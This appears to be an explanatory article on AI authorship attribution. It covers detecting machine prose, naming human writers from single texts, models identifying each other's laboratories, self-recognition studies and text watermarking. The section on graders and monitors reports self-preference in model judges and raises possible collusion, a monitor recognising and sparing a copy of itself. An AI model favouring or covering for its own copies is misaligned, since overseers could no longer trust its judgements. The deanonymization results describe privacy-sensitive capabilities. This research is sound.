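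The model can learn to name the writer through the same process. Web pages often show a byline, signature or username beside the text, and predicting those tokens means connecting a way of writing with a name. The model ends up with something like a reference sample for each writer whose work appears often enough in its training data, but this information is spread across its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, so nobody can look up which writers it covers.

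### The same prompt for both questions

Desai and colleagues tested both abilities in November 2026. They gave each model one text and an instruction, with no web access, tools, writing samples or list of candidates. The model had to list the text's main features, quote an example of each, and note what each feature suggested about who wrote the text and how strongly. It then had to weigh this evidence, name the deciding factor and answer.

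The two questions differ only in the task description and the form of the answer. When asked whether a person or a machine wrote the text, the model estimates the share of the prose that AI produced and, separately, the share of the ideas. A prose estimate of 0.5 or more counts as "machine". When asked which person wrote the text, the model must give a name and a confidence level, even if it is unsure.

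The elaborate prompt made little difference to judgements about prose but improved judgements about ideas. On about 5,500 documents, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol judged the prose correctly 88% of the time with a bare question and 90% with the elaborate prompt. Its accuracy on ideas rose from 85% to 97%.

### Human or machine

For this question, Desai and colleagues used 36,427 documents from 24 public benchmarks, including peer reviews, student essays, news, fiction and web pages. People wrote 11,689 of them unaided, and models wrote 16,149. Nearly all the rest contained human ideas that a model had written up, rewritten or polished.

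| Detector | Fully machine-written texts caught | Human texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.3% | 0.01% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.6% | 0.10% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.9% | 0.10% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 93.4% | 2.15% |
| Pangram 4.1 (trained detector) | 96.7% | 0% |

Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts and Pangram flagged none. These counts are too small to rank the two, since they are consistent with true false-positive rates of up to about 0.05% for Carbon and 0.03% for Pangram.

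The false positive rates cover only English texts that the researchers trusted to be human. The researchers left out 2,002 other documents, including all those in other languages, because machine translation or AI-written additions might have affected them. Counting those documents as human raises Carbon's false positive rate to 0.3%, though some of the apparent errors may be correct detections.

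The models were less accurate on texts that expressed human ideas in machine prose. The three strongest models in the table recognised the prose as a machine's in 81–83% of these cases. Some of the texts had been edited very lightly. In one benchmark's lightest version, a model had typically changed only 2% of the words.

Since the benchmarks are public, the models may have been trained on some of the documents. To check, the researchers collected 1,000 news and opinion articles published on 10 and 11 November 2026. Pangram labelled 188 of them as machine-written. Carbon flagged 78% of those 188, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 flagged 95%. Of the 812 that Pangram labelled human, Carbon flagged 0.5% and Fable 1.8%. Nobody knows who wrote these articles, so some of the disagreements may be Pangram's mistakes. On 200 new stories of known origin, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did almost as well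 as they did on older fiction.

This ability is recent. On a smaller sample of 860 documents, average accuracy on prose was 55% for GPT-4o (2024), 75% for GPT-5.2 (December 2025), and 94% for Fable 5.2. Across 61 models, the share of documents on which a model judged both prose and ideas correctly had a correlation of 0.94 with its general ability. Detection seems to improve along with a model's other skills, without special training for the task.

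### Which person

To test whether models could name a text's author, Desai and colleagues needed texts whose authorship the models could not have memorised. Their largest source was 15,136 confidential peer reviews by 3,342 reviewers for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). One of the researchers, a former program co-chair of the conference, ran this part of the study alone, so the others never saw the reviews. Six researchers also contributed 398 of their own private reviews.

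The other texts were public, and all appeared after Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, so that model can't have trained on them. Fable 5.2 came out in November, but Anthropic says its knowledge cutoff is June. The researchers removed bylines, usernames and other direct identifiers but kept citations.

| Texts | Number | Named by Fable 5.2 | Named by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55% | 49% |
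| Private reviews by six researchers | 398 | 56% | 41% |
| Language-processing papers (any co-author counts) | 120 | 46% | 35% |
| Stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32% | 20% |
| Reddit comments of at least 200 words | 1,258 | 31% | 17% |
| Published journal reviews | 1,559 | 21% | 15% |

In the ICML figures, a name counts as correct even if the first name is abbreviated or a middle name is missing. Requiring an exact match lowers Fable's score to 50%. Someone picking at random from the full list of reviewers would be right 0.03% of the time.

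Fable did best on published reviews for the *Nature* family of journals, naming 78% of the reviewers. Its low score on journal reviews as a whole is largely due to AI-generated reviews. Pangram labelled 770 of the 1,559 reviews as AI-generated, and Fable named the reviewer for 3.5% of those, compared with 45% of the reviews Pangram labelled human. The two groups of reviewers may differ in other ways, but writing with a chatbot probably removes much of what would identify the reviewer.

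On Reddit, Fable named the account behind 79% of comments in a forum on the programming language C++, but only 13% in one on anthropology. Overall, it named the account behind 31% of comments. The share of accounts it named at least once was lower, at 26%, because the most active users contributed more comments and were easier to recognise.

### What makes a writer recognisable

A model's rating of its own familiarity with the writer best predicted whether it would succeed. The researchers gave each model only a name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity from 0 to 3. Fable correctly attributed 76% of the ICML reviews by reviewers it rated 3 and none of those by reviewers it rated 0.

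Familiarity probably reflects how much of a person's writing the model saw in training, although nobody outside the AI labs can check. Fable also identified people more often when they had a larger public presence, which fits this explanation. It named the author of 2% of comments from Reddit accounts with no activity in the forum over the previous year, and of 69% from accounts with more than 500 posts and comments. It named the author of 4% of stories by people without a profile on Goodreads, a book-rating site, and of all 34 stories by authors with more than 10,000 ratings there.

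Among Reddit accounts with similar levels of activity, the ratings still helped to predict which ones Opus would name. It named between 17% and 56% of those it rated familiar, and at most 14% of the others. One model's ratings also helped to predict another model's successes, as one would expect if the models had trained on much of the same public text.

In another experiment, Opus wrote two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit accounts, given only the username and the forum, and then had to name the account being imitated. It succeeded at least once for 45% of the accounts that it had both rated familiar and recognised from real comments, and for none of the accounts that met neither condition. Knowing a writer therefore seems to help with both imitation and recognition. However, Opus was judging its own imitations, and it might recognise a caricature that no reader would associate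 with the person.

More reasoning helps most with writers who are slightly familiar to a model. The table shows Fable's accuracy on 442 Reddit comments at its lowest and highest reasoning-effort settings.

| Fable's familiarity with the account | Lowest effort | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0% | 8% |
| A little familiar | 8% | 38% |
| Moderately familiar | 70% | 85% |
| Very familiar | 88% | 89% |

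Only 19 accounts fell into the "a little familiar" group, so the size of that gain is uncertain. Similarly, reasoning helps models recall rare facts more than it helps them recall common ones.

Fable also did better on longer texts. It named the author of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, although longer stories may tend to come from better-known authors. It identified the reviewer for 68% of the six researchers' ordinary reviews but only 31% of their much shorter meta-reviews, which summarise other people's reviews.

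Fable's stated confidence also helps separate its correct answers from its mistakes. On the public texts, its stated confidence was 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were correct. Its overall accuracy on these texts was 27%, so only about 7% of its other answers were correct. An investigator who ignored the less confident answers would correctly name the author of roughly 22% of the texts. The comparable figure in the 100,000-blog study was about 10%, even with a complete list of candidates, though the texts were different.

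Across five runs of the same question on the Reddit comments, Fable was right every time on 25% of the comments and wrong every time on 63%. When its answer changed, it usually changed from one wrong name to another.

### Style or subject matter

Like older stylometric programs, a model that names the right person may have recognised the subject rather than the style.

Peer reviewers sometimes cite their own papers, though only 106 of the 1,559 journal reviews did so. Fable named the reviewer for 80% of those and 17% of the rest. Self-citations help a great deal, but they can't explain most of Fable's successes on journal reviews, because the self-citing reviews accounted for only about a quarter of its correct answers.

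Expert knowledge of a field can also reveal an author. Desai and colleagues took 34 new papers that Pangram labelled human and asked Opus to name two researchers who worked on each paper's problem, without asking who wrote the paper. With only five keywords, Opus named one of the authors for 12% of the papers. With the title and abstract, it did so for 53%. Given the full text and asked the usual authorship question, it was right for 76%. Topic alone was enough for about half the papers. The full text adds citations, methods and results as well as style, so the increase to 76% doesn't measure the effect of style alone.

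To better estimate how much style contributes, the researchers had Google's Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to disguise the author's style while keeping the meaning, then asked Opus and Argon to name the authors. Accuracy on the private reviews fell from about 41% to 15%. Opus's accuracy fell from 17% to 10% on Reddit comments, but only from 35% to 31% on papers. Wording seems to matter a great deal in reviews but much less in papers, where the subject reveals more about who wrote them. These estimates are rough because a rewrite can leave some of the author's habits in place and blur some of the content.

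*Truesight* proposes further controls to separate style from content more cleanly, such as masking names and places, standardising punctuation and shuffling sentences. It also suggests testing a person's writing in several genres. Piper's progress report and fantasy novel come close to this, and they suggest that Claude recognised her style. Her college essay is weaker evidence because its subject, competitive policy debating, may have been a clue.

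The models' own explanations can't establish how they reached their answers. Fable attributed a new story in *The New Yorker* to Joyce Carol Oates with 93% confidence and gave plausible-sounding stylistic and thematic reasons, including sentence fragments and menacing speech without quotation marks. But Piper found that some explanations for correct guesses about her were "absolute nonsense", and she suspected that the models made them up afterwards. When Desai and colleagues checked factual claims in explanations of the ICML reviews, a model with web search found support for 96% of them, but that doesn't show that those claims led the attributing model to its answers.

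Models also use content to detect machine authorship. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Opus argued that the text must predate language models because of a date it contained. When it used the same argument on machine-written versions of human ideas, its accuracy on the prose fell from 80% to 35%. Overall, such dates seldom decided the verdict. Replacing every year with 2026 in 190 documents changed at most four verdicts for each of the three strongest models, no more than changed when the same prompt was run twice.

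### Matching accounts by their facts

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an AI agent could identify people from the content of their posts. The study began with 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their accounts to LinkedIn. A language model summarised each user's posts as a profile of stated and inferred facts, such as career history and interests, and removed names and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify the person from the profile. It named 226 users (67%) correctly and 25 incorrectly, at a cost of one to four dollars per profile.

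The agent worked from a summary in another model's words, so it never needed to compare anyone's prose. In a different experiment, the researchers reduced Reddit users' posts to lists of film reviews, then tried to match each person's activity in one film forum with their activity in others. With the threshold set so that 90% of matches were correct, they matched 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

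Lermen and colleagues also matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts without web search, by comparing facts drawn from each and having a model choose among the closest matches. At the same 90% precision, they found 68% of the correct accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. Earlier work using stylometry had succeeded about 12% of the time in matching two blogs by the same person among 100,000. The comparison favours the newer study because, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, people who openly link their accounts have little reason to hide their employer or city.

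These methods use an account's whole history, plus either the web or a pool of candidates, whereas in Desai and colleagues' test Fable works from a single text and what it learned in training. The results also show that a person can be easy to identify for reasons unrelated to style. A complaint that mentions a broken lift, a night shift and a transfer from the Leeds office might point to Dana even if a chatbot had rewritten every sentence.

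### Which question was easier

The fairest comparison uses one model for both tasks. On the sample of 860 documents, Fable correctly labelled all 229 human texts and 96.5% of the 287 fully machine-written ones. It named the right person for 55% of the ICML reviews and 31% of the Reddit comments. If "identifying the individual" means naming a person without a list of candidates, then it was much harder for Fable than telling human from machine, which is the opposite of what the claim would suggest.

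The gap nearly disappears for well-known writers. Fable named every author with more than 10,000 Goodreads ratings and about 89% of the Reddit accounts very familiar to it. The Goodreads result comes from only 34 stories, however, and a model with 92% accuracy would have about a 6% chance of naming every author correctly.

This comparison is limited because Fable answered the two questions about different texts, mostly older benchmark documents for one and private or new writing for the other. The reviewer question also has far more possible answers, so naming the right reviewer half the time requires far more information from the texts than always telling human from machine, even though it means many more mistakes.

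Desai and colleagues also did not test closed-set attribution, where the claim is strongest. A suitable experiment would give a model the office complaint and samples from five employees, and ask which of them wrote it. The same model would then judge whether each of several complaints, some written by chatbots, was human or machine-written. The study therefore neither supports nor contradicts the claim about short lists of known people. It also did not test verification.

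One of the researchers works at Pangram Labs, which provided credits for the study. The researchers used Pangram's labels to decide which recent texts to exclude from some of the naming results, and as the standard for the 1,000 new articles. The ICML result depends on neither use. The finding that general-purpose models match Pangram at detection does not serve the company's commercial interest. Another researcher works at Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models.

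Detection may have come out ahead because the models were more familiar with chatbot prose than with most people's writing. A model can't identify a writer whose work it has never seen, however consistent that writer's style is. By one estimate that Desai and colleagues cite, AI wrote about 31% of the text on good-quality web pages from August 2026. Future models will learn from even more chatbot prose, while most people will still have published very little. In the same study, the strongest models also named the laboratory behind nearly every text from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose models are the most widely used.

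## How AI models identify one another's writing

Attribution works when an author writes consistently, differs from the other candidates and has left enough text for comparison. Language models easily produce enough text, but they may not differ enough from one another, because companies train them on much of the same web text and sometimes on the outputs of other companies' models.

### Treating a model as an author

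In *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024) applied ordinary stylometry to text from models that are now old. They counted short sequences of words, characters and parts of speech in public collections of human and machine text, and called a model's characteristic frequencies its fingerprint. On one collection, a simple classifier using these counts distinguished text by people, ChatGPT and Claude with an average F1 score of 0.911.

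Changing the kind of text did not significantly affect the results, but the classifier detected far fewer machine texts from models missing from its training data. It had apparently learned patterns specific to particular models more than patterns common to machine text. Chat models were easier to detect than base models even though they used parts of speech in proportions slightly closer to those of human writers, which shows that text can resemble human writing on one measure and still be easy to recognise on others.

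In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to tell models apart. They gave every model in a group the same prompts, collected 11,000 texts from each, and trained a neural network on 10,000 of each model's texts to identify the source. The table shows the network's accuracy on texts it had not seen, including a test with a single model at different temperatures.

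| Sources to tell apart | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Five chat models from different companies | 97.1% | 20% |
| Four small open chat models from different companies | 96.3% | 25% |
| The base versions of those four | 87.3% | 25% |
| Four sizes of the model Qwen2.5 | 59.8% | 25% |
| One model at five temperatures | 37.9% | 20% |

Much of the evidence is in the choice of words. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) reports that attribution among the five chat models was 88.9% accurate after the researchers shuffled the words of each answer, and 73.1% accurate from formatting marks alone, such as headings and bullet points. Content matters too, because accuracy stayed above 90% when another model rephrased or translated the answers.

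These accuracies are higher than those in the older tests on human writers, but the classifier had far more training data. With only ten training samples, it was right about 40% of the time on the four small chat models, and its accuracy kept improving up to about 10,000 samples.

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, tested newer models with only 799 prompts. Their classifier picked the right one of eight model families 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Accuracy was still 67% after they removed the answers' opening and closing words, formatting, capitals and punctuation. Attribution relies on authors writing differently, and closely related authors, such as the Brontë sisters, differ less. Models within a family were likewise much harder to tell apart. For pairs of Llama models, accuracy was between 61% and 72%, compared with 50% for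 guessing.

### Where the habits come from

Training data seems to account for many of a model's habits. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, had six open base models continue the first 50 characters of web pages. A neural classifier identified the right model 85% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Some of the clues probably came from how each company had collected and cleaned its web pages. For example, the Japanese model Sarashina2 often produced "XXXX", which masks telephone numbers and email addresses on web pages.

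Suzuki and colleagues trained small models on identical text to test whether the models' writing could still be told apart. A classifier identified which of three model sizes had produced a text 56% of the time. They also compared three models of the same size that differed only in their random seed, which determines a model's starting weights and the order in which it receives the training text. The classifier identified the right one 46% of the time. Guessing would be right 33% of the time in both cases. Accidents of training therefore leave detectable but weak differences in models' writing, and these faded as training continued.

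Post-training, in which developers teach a base model to answer as an assistant, has a much larger effect on a model's writing. Sun and colleagues could tell the base and chat versions of one Qwen model apart 96.8% of the time, about as well as they could tell apart chat models made by different companies.

Sampling settings leave very little trace in a model's text. When Sun and colleagues tried to tell apart pairs of sampling methods on one Llama model, their best accuracy was 59.6%, against 50% for guessing. Schnell lists sampling settings among the reasons one named model is several sources in practice, but on this evidence the model's version and post-training matter far more. Simple instructions didn't hide the source. Asking the four small chat models for short answers lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 93.0%, and asking for plain text lowered it to 91.4%.

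### Naming the laboratory

These classifiers choose from a fixed list and learn from labelled samples. Desai and colleagues gave frontier models no list and no samples, as in their test on human authors. They had 34 models each write about 25 stories, 25 news articles and 25 opinion pieces. The models came from 11 laboratories and were released between September 2024 and October 2026. They then asked five frontier models to name the laboratory and the exact model behind every text.

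| Model giving the answer | Right laboratory: Anthropic, Google or OpenAI text | Right laboratory: text from the other eight | Right exact model: all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Sol and DeepSeek mostly answered OpenAI or Anthropic whatever the text, so even their correct answers are weak evidence of recognition.

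Fable's success at naming the exact model that wrote a text depended on the model's age. It named the right one for 64% of texts from the three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same laboratory instead. This is probably because text labelled with a new model's name takes time to reach the web, and longer to reach another model's training data.

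A laboratory's style persists from one model to the next. Opus 5.5 recognised OpenAI's and Google's writing even in text from two models released after it. A detector that doesn't know a laboratory's newest model may therefore still identify the laboratory, provided the new model writes like its predecessors.

Fable, Opus and Argon described the three laboratories' styles in similar terms. They associated GPT with hedged claims and aphorisms, Claude with dry wit, quiet endings and a charitable treatment of opposing views, and Gemini with stacked adjectives, clichés and invented sources in news articles. They also cited punctuation, such as Claude's spaces around dashes. As with human authors, an explanation may not reveal what led a model to its answer.

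### When one model learns from another

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, can make both models harder to identify. Sun and colleagues warn that a model trained this way can inherit many of the other's habits.

The clearest case of misattribution in Desai and colleagues' results is Kimi K3, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. Fable attributed 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of texts by K2.6 to Moonshot. But Fable, Opus and Argon each attributed at least 89% of texts by the next release, K3, to Claude. They did the same with texts by GLM-5.3, from the Chinese laboratory Zhipu. Anthropic has accused both companies of distilling Claude. The detectors also attributed most texts by xAI's Grok 4.7 to GPT, and Elon Musk has testified that xAI "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

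The rival explanation is that a detector falls back on a famous name when it doesn't recognise a text. This does seem to happen. Opus attributed 88% of the older Kimi K2's texts to Claude, and Argon 93%, though both cited few of the traits that set Claude apart. Desai and colleagues think fallback explains most of the cases in which the detectors attributed an open model's text to Claude.

That explanation fits K3 less well. The detectors cited Claude's traits, such as dry wit, far more often for K3 than for earlier Kimi models. A separate stylometric analysis, which didn't depend on the detectors' answers, found the same shift. Novelty alone is also a poor explanation, since Opus could name the laboratories behind two models newer than itself. If K3 had written like K2.6, Fable should have had a good chance of recognising Moonshot's style.

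K3 therefore probably writes like Claude, but the resemblance can't show how K3 acquired the style. A model might pick up some of Claude's habits from web pages that Claude wrote. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses.

A model can remain distinguishable from the one it was distilled from. Modarres and colleagues tested three pairs, each a teacher and a smaller model distilled from it. Their classifier told the two apart 75%, 78% and 99.6% of the time. The classifier had samples from both models and only two possible answers, while Fable had to name K3 without being given any samples. An investigator with access to both Claude and K3 could probably tell them apart much better than Fable did.

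### Recognising a model and recognising oneself

A chatbot asked whether it wrote a text normally has no memory of the conversation in which it might have done so. *AwarenessBench* (2026) calls this task "amnesic authorship attribution", because the model can rely only on statistical regularities in the text. It is a form of authorship verification in which the model doing the analysis is also the candidate author.

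*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) found that ten leading models of the time were very bad at identifying one another's writing. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500. Each then judged every text in two ways, first by saying whether it had written the text itself, and then by choosing the author from a list of the ten models.

On the first question, the models averaged 82% accuracy for short texts and 72% for long ones, below the 90% they would have scored by always answering "no". On the second question, they were right between 10% and 11% of the time, and random guessing would have scored 10%. GPT and Claude models had written 40% of the texts but received 94% of the guesses for short texts and 98% for long ones. Only four or five of the ten models ever named themselves.

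The models' written reasoning suggests some causes of their mistakes. They often associated good writing with GPT and Claude, and some lacked basic knowledge about themselves. GPT-5 sometimes reasoned that "gpt-5" must be a fake name because OpenAI hadn't released it yet. When the researchers asked GLM who it was, it answered Claude half the time. In one case, GPT-5 treated "not merely X but Y" as a sign of Claude, though Gemini had written the text and used "not merely" more than any other model in the study.

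Fable's results show that newer models are much better at recognising which laboratory's model wrote a text, but this doesn't mean they can recognise their own writing. Fable came out after the 34 models that wrote the texts, so none of the texts were its own. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote about 75 of the roughly 2,550 texts. It named the exact model correctly for only 0.1% of the whole set, or two or three texts, so it can hardly ever have identified itself. It may not have known its own version name.

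### Familiarity without a name

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found signs of self-recognition without asking models who wrote a text. They measured entropy, which describes how widely a model spreads its probabilities for the next token. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits, but if one has a probability of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, it is about 0.24 bits.

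Five open chat models each answered the same 20 prompts, and then each read all five sets of answers. Every model had its lowest entropy when reading its own answers. If authorship made no difference, this would happen about once in 3,000 tries. The result can't be explained by one model's answers being easy for everyone to predict, since all five readers would then have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers. The result also held when all five models wrote as pirates.

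The largest models had entropy about 0.1 to 0.6 bits per token lower on their own text than on other text. This effect grew with model size and was essentially absent in models with about two billion parameters. A base version of Llama didn't show it, and in OLMo-3 it appeared after the first stage of post-training.

Part of the explanation appears to be that a model's own text contains fewer words to which it would have assigned a low probability. A run of unsurprising words makes the model's next predictions more confident. When G. and Lindsey strengthened the internal signal for surprise in a Llama model, the entropy of its predictions rose. Likelihood detectors similarly rely on how probable a text is under a model.

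Both findings can be true because the studies measured different things. Entropy is automatically lower on familiar text, and researchers measured this effect across many tokens. To answer Bai and colleagues' questions correctly, a model would have to use that familiarity, connect it with the right name and then give that name, and it could fail at any of these steps. In one case, GPT-5 leaned towards "no" on the grounds that it shouldn't claim authorship without being certain. The studies also tested different models, so neither shows how the other's models would have done.

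*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) found a similar gap inside single models. In 13 of 25 open models, internal activity distinguished the model's own messages in a conversation from other text, but six of the 13 failed to recognise their messages when asked. No model without this distinguishing activity recognised its own messages.

Models can sometimes use a different kind of evidence within one conversation. G. and Lindsey asked Llama 3.1 to name a food and then report whether someone else had supplied the opening words of its answer. The model often detected supplied words by comparing the answer with a topic it had chosen while reading the question. If the researchers replaced that stored topic with haggis, for example, the model no longer detected that an answer about haggis had been supplied. The comparison didn't use the surprise signal, so this ability is separate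 from the entropy effect.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar result for Claude Opus 4.1. When researchers at Anthropic inserted the word "bread" into the model's answer, it called the word an accident, but it accepted the word as intended when they also planted the internal pattern for bread earlier in the conversation. Lindsey calls such introspective abilities "highly unreliable". They also depend on a record of the current conversation, which doesn't exist for text pasted in from elsewhere.

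### Whether models favour their own work

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers, and sometimes a model grades its own. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) tested whether models favour answers they recognise as their own. Five open models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their choices. Each then judged pairs of answers that were not labelled by author. The pairs of most interest were those in which the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right.

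In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the judge which of the two answers it had written. Across nearly 6,700 of these cases, recognising an answer as its own had a correlation of 0.63 with preferring it. DeepSeek-V3 was the most accurate judge overall, but was less accurate than two Llama 4 models when its own answer was wrong. It also judged that it had beaten other models 73% of the time, when the true figure was 66%.

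A judge seems to prefer its own answer only partly because it recognises its own style. Replacing two words in the judge's answer with synonyms reduced both recognition and preference. But both increased when the judge had reworded the other answer in its own style, which should have made the two answers look alike. The judges had apparently begun to choose the answer they agreed with. Some of the correlation between recognition and preference may therefore arise because a judge picks the answer it agrees with, whether asked which is better or which is its own.

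Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested self-preference in texts where opinions mattered less, using data from a 2025 study by Laurito and colleagues. In that study, five models chose between a person's and a model's description of the same product, paper or film. The table compares how often the models chose descriptions they had written themselves with how often they chose those written by another of the five.

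| Description of | Own text chosen over a person's | Other models' text chosen over a person's |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% |
| Research papers | 60.5% | 61.5% |
| Films | 67.4% | 62.0% |

Averaged over the three groups, models preferred their own text by 1.9 percentage points. Randomly reassigning which model counted as "self" produced a difference at least that large 14% of the time, so the data give no good evidence that models prefer their own text. The study could easily have missed a preference of less than about four points, and all five models are old. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on its business.

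The preference for machine writing in general was far larger. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones at least 77% of the time, while human judges did so 36% of the time.

The two studies are reasonably consistent. In the reading test, the two answers disagreed, so a judge could favour its own by judging the question the same way again. The product descriptions used the same facts, so they differed mostly in style. A model's own style may add little to its preference for its own text when the texts don't disagree. Other results are mixed. Żatuchin cites a study by Yang and colleagues in which 20 judges compared pairs of answers of equal quality. Eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's.

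### When one model grades or monitors another

Removing the author's name doesn't make a model an impartial grader of its own work. If the grader is prone to the same mistake as the writer, it may approve the mistake without recognising the writer's style. Using a different model from the same family may not remove the bias either. Żatuchin cites work by Awuni and colleagues in which judges never scored their own answers but still scored models from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 points higher. A grader from another company should share fewer errors, although distillation can make supposedly independent models more alike.

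A model that monitors another might also recognise a copy of itself. Bai and colleagues mention collusion as a possible risk if models learned to favour themselves or their allies. The evidence makes it quite plausible that the strongest models can recognise which laboratory's model wrote a text, and a model could respond automatically to familiar text without being able to name itself. But these experiments measured recognition and preference, not whether a monitor would ignore misconduct by a copy, which would also require a reason to protect it.

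A label can affect how a model judges a text even if the model doesn't recognize the writing. Żatuchin reports a finding by Chae and colleagues that labelling a text as the judge's own was enough to change the text's score. If a log shows which model a monitor is checking, the monitor doesn't need to infer this from style.

The same ability can help an investigator trace the source of a text. If the office complaint came from a recent model by Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, Fable would probably identify the right laboratory but the wrong version. The answer would be much less reliable if the text could plausibly have come from a distilled model. Suppose an investigator has equal numbers of texts by Claude and Kimi K3, and a detector attributes nearly all of Claude's texts and 89% of K3's to Claude. About 47% of the texts it attributes to Claude would be K3's. Samples from both models would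 help the investigator more than a higher confidence score from the same detector.

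## Watermarks: a planted signal in place of style

A laboratory can make its models' text easier to trace by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern in the word choices that someone with a secret key can test for. The test doesn't depend on style, so a text by Kimi K3 wouldn't pass as Claude's merely because it reads like Claude's.

### A false positive rate known in advance

A style detector's false positive rate depends on whose writing it checks, and nobody has a representative sample of human writing. For a watermark test, that rate is the chance that text written without the key would match the pattern. Because the developer generates the pattern at random, anyone can calculate that chance without collecting human texts.

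Suppose the developer tosses a coin for every pair of neighbouring words and calls the pair "green" if the coin lands heads. About half the pairs used by people who have never seen the results will be green, whether the writers are schoolchildren, lawyers or second-language writers. Garland showed that a style detector must often flag a student who happens to write like the model. With a watermark test, even a student who wrote exactly like the model would match the watermark only by luck. The AUROC bound for unmarked text doesn't limit this test, because the bound applies to a reader who has only the text, and the test also uses the key, which is the record of coin results.

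Watermark detection is a form of authorship verification, with the key in place of a suspect's reference sample. A match is evidence that one provider's model produced some of the text. The lack of a match is much less informative, since the author could be a person, a model without a watermark, or a model with a different key.

### Green and red tokens

Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced the best-known scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), which Adobe describes as one of the foundational approaches. At each step, the program that runs the model does the following:

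1. It combines the secret key with the preceding token, or the last few, to get a starting number for a random number generator.
2. It uses the generator to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, here of equal size.
3. It raises the probabilities of the green tokens and lowers those of the red ones.
4. It draws the next token, then makes a new split for the one after.

Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Suppose the model gives "overcast" and "grey" a 50% chance each, and only "overcast" is green. If the program multiplies the weight of green tokens by 2.7, the chance of "overcast" rises to 73%. After a different preceding word, "grey" might be the green one. When one token is almost certain, the change makes hardly any difference. A red token's probability would fall only from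 99.9% to 99.7%.

To test a text, the key holder recreates the splits and counts the green tokens, without needing to run the model. If *T* is the number of tokens, *G* the number of green ones and γ the green share of the vocabulary, the score is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Someone writing 200 tokens without the key should use about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07. A text with 130 green tokens therefore has a z-score of 30/7.07, or 4.24. The chance of a score at least that high is about 1 in 90,000 on a bell curve, or about 1 in 75,000 by exact counting. A school that used this threshold on 10,000 essays that students wrote themselves would expect about 0.1 false flags.

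### When text repeats itself

The calculation assumes that each token is a separate coin toss. But a given token always has the same colour when the token before it is the same, so a text that repeats "terms and conditions" 20 times repeats the same few tosses.

Suppose every pair in the 200-token text appears exactly twice. The text then has only 100 separate tosses, each counted double, and the standard deviation of the green count is 10 instead of 7.07. A count of 130 is only three standard deviations above average, which happens by chance about once in 740 texts. The usual remedy is to count each distinct pair once. The count is then 65 green pairs out of 100, which gives a z-score of 3 and the right error rate.

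A weaker version of the problem remains across texts. Before the developer picks a key, the false positive rate is the same for all writers, but the key then fixes the colours. If Dana's favourite phrases happen to be green under it, Dana's essays will all score slightly high. Using several preceding tokens to make each split reduces this effect, because people repeat long sequences less often than pairs.

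### Keeping the model's probabilities unchanged on average

Favouring green tokens changes what the model writes, because it raises their probability above what the model assigned. Later schemes avoid this by changing only the source of the randomness. Anthropic compares the idea to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves look just as random to the players, but someone who knows pi could later recognise them.

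Scott Aaronson proposed the first such scheme in 2022. It uses the key and the preceding words to assign every possible next token a number *r* between 0 and 1. The program then picks the token with the highest r^(1/p), where *p* is the token's probability.

| Next word | Probability | Keyed number | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| overcast | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.315 |
| grey | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.475 |
| windy | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.028 |

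"Grey" wins here, but across all possible keyed numbers "overcast" would win exactly 60% of the time, which is the probability the model gave it. The winner tends to have a high keyed number, so the detector adds up −ln(1 − r) over the words of the text. The average per word is 1 in unmarked text and higher in marked text, for example 1.5 where the model gave two words a 50% probability each.

Once the key and the context are fixed, though, the scheme is deterministic. In *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) mention that it tends to give identical outputs for identical prompts. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's first draft and asks for another may get the same one again.

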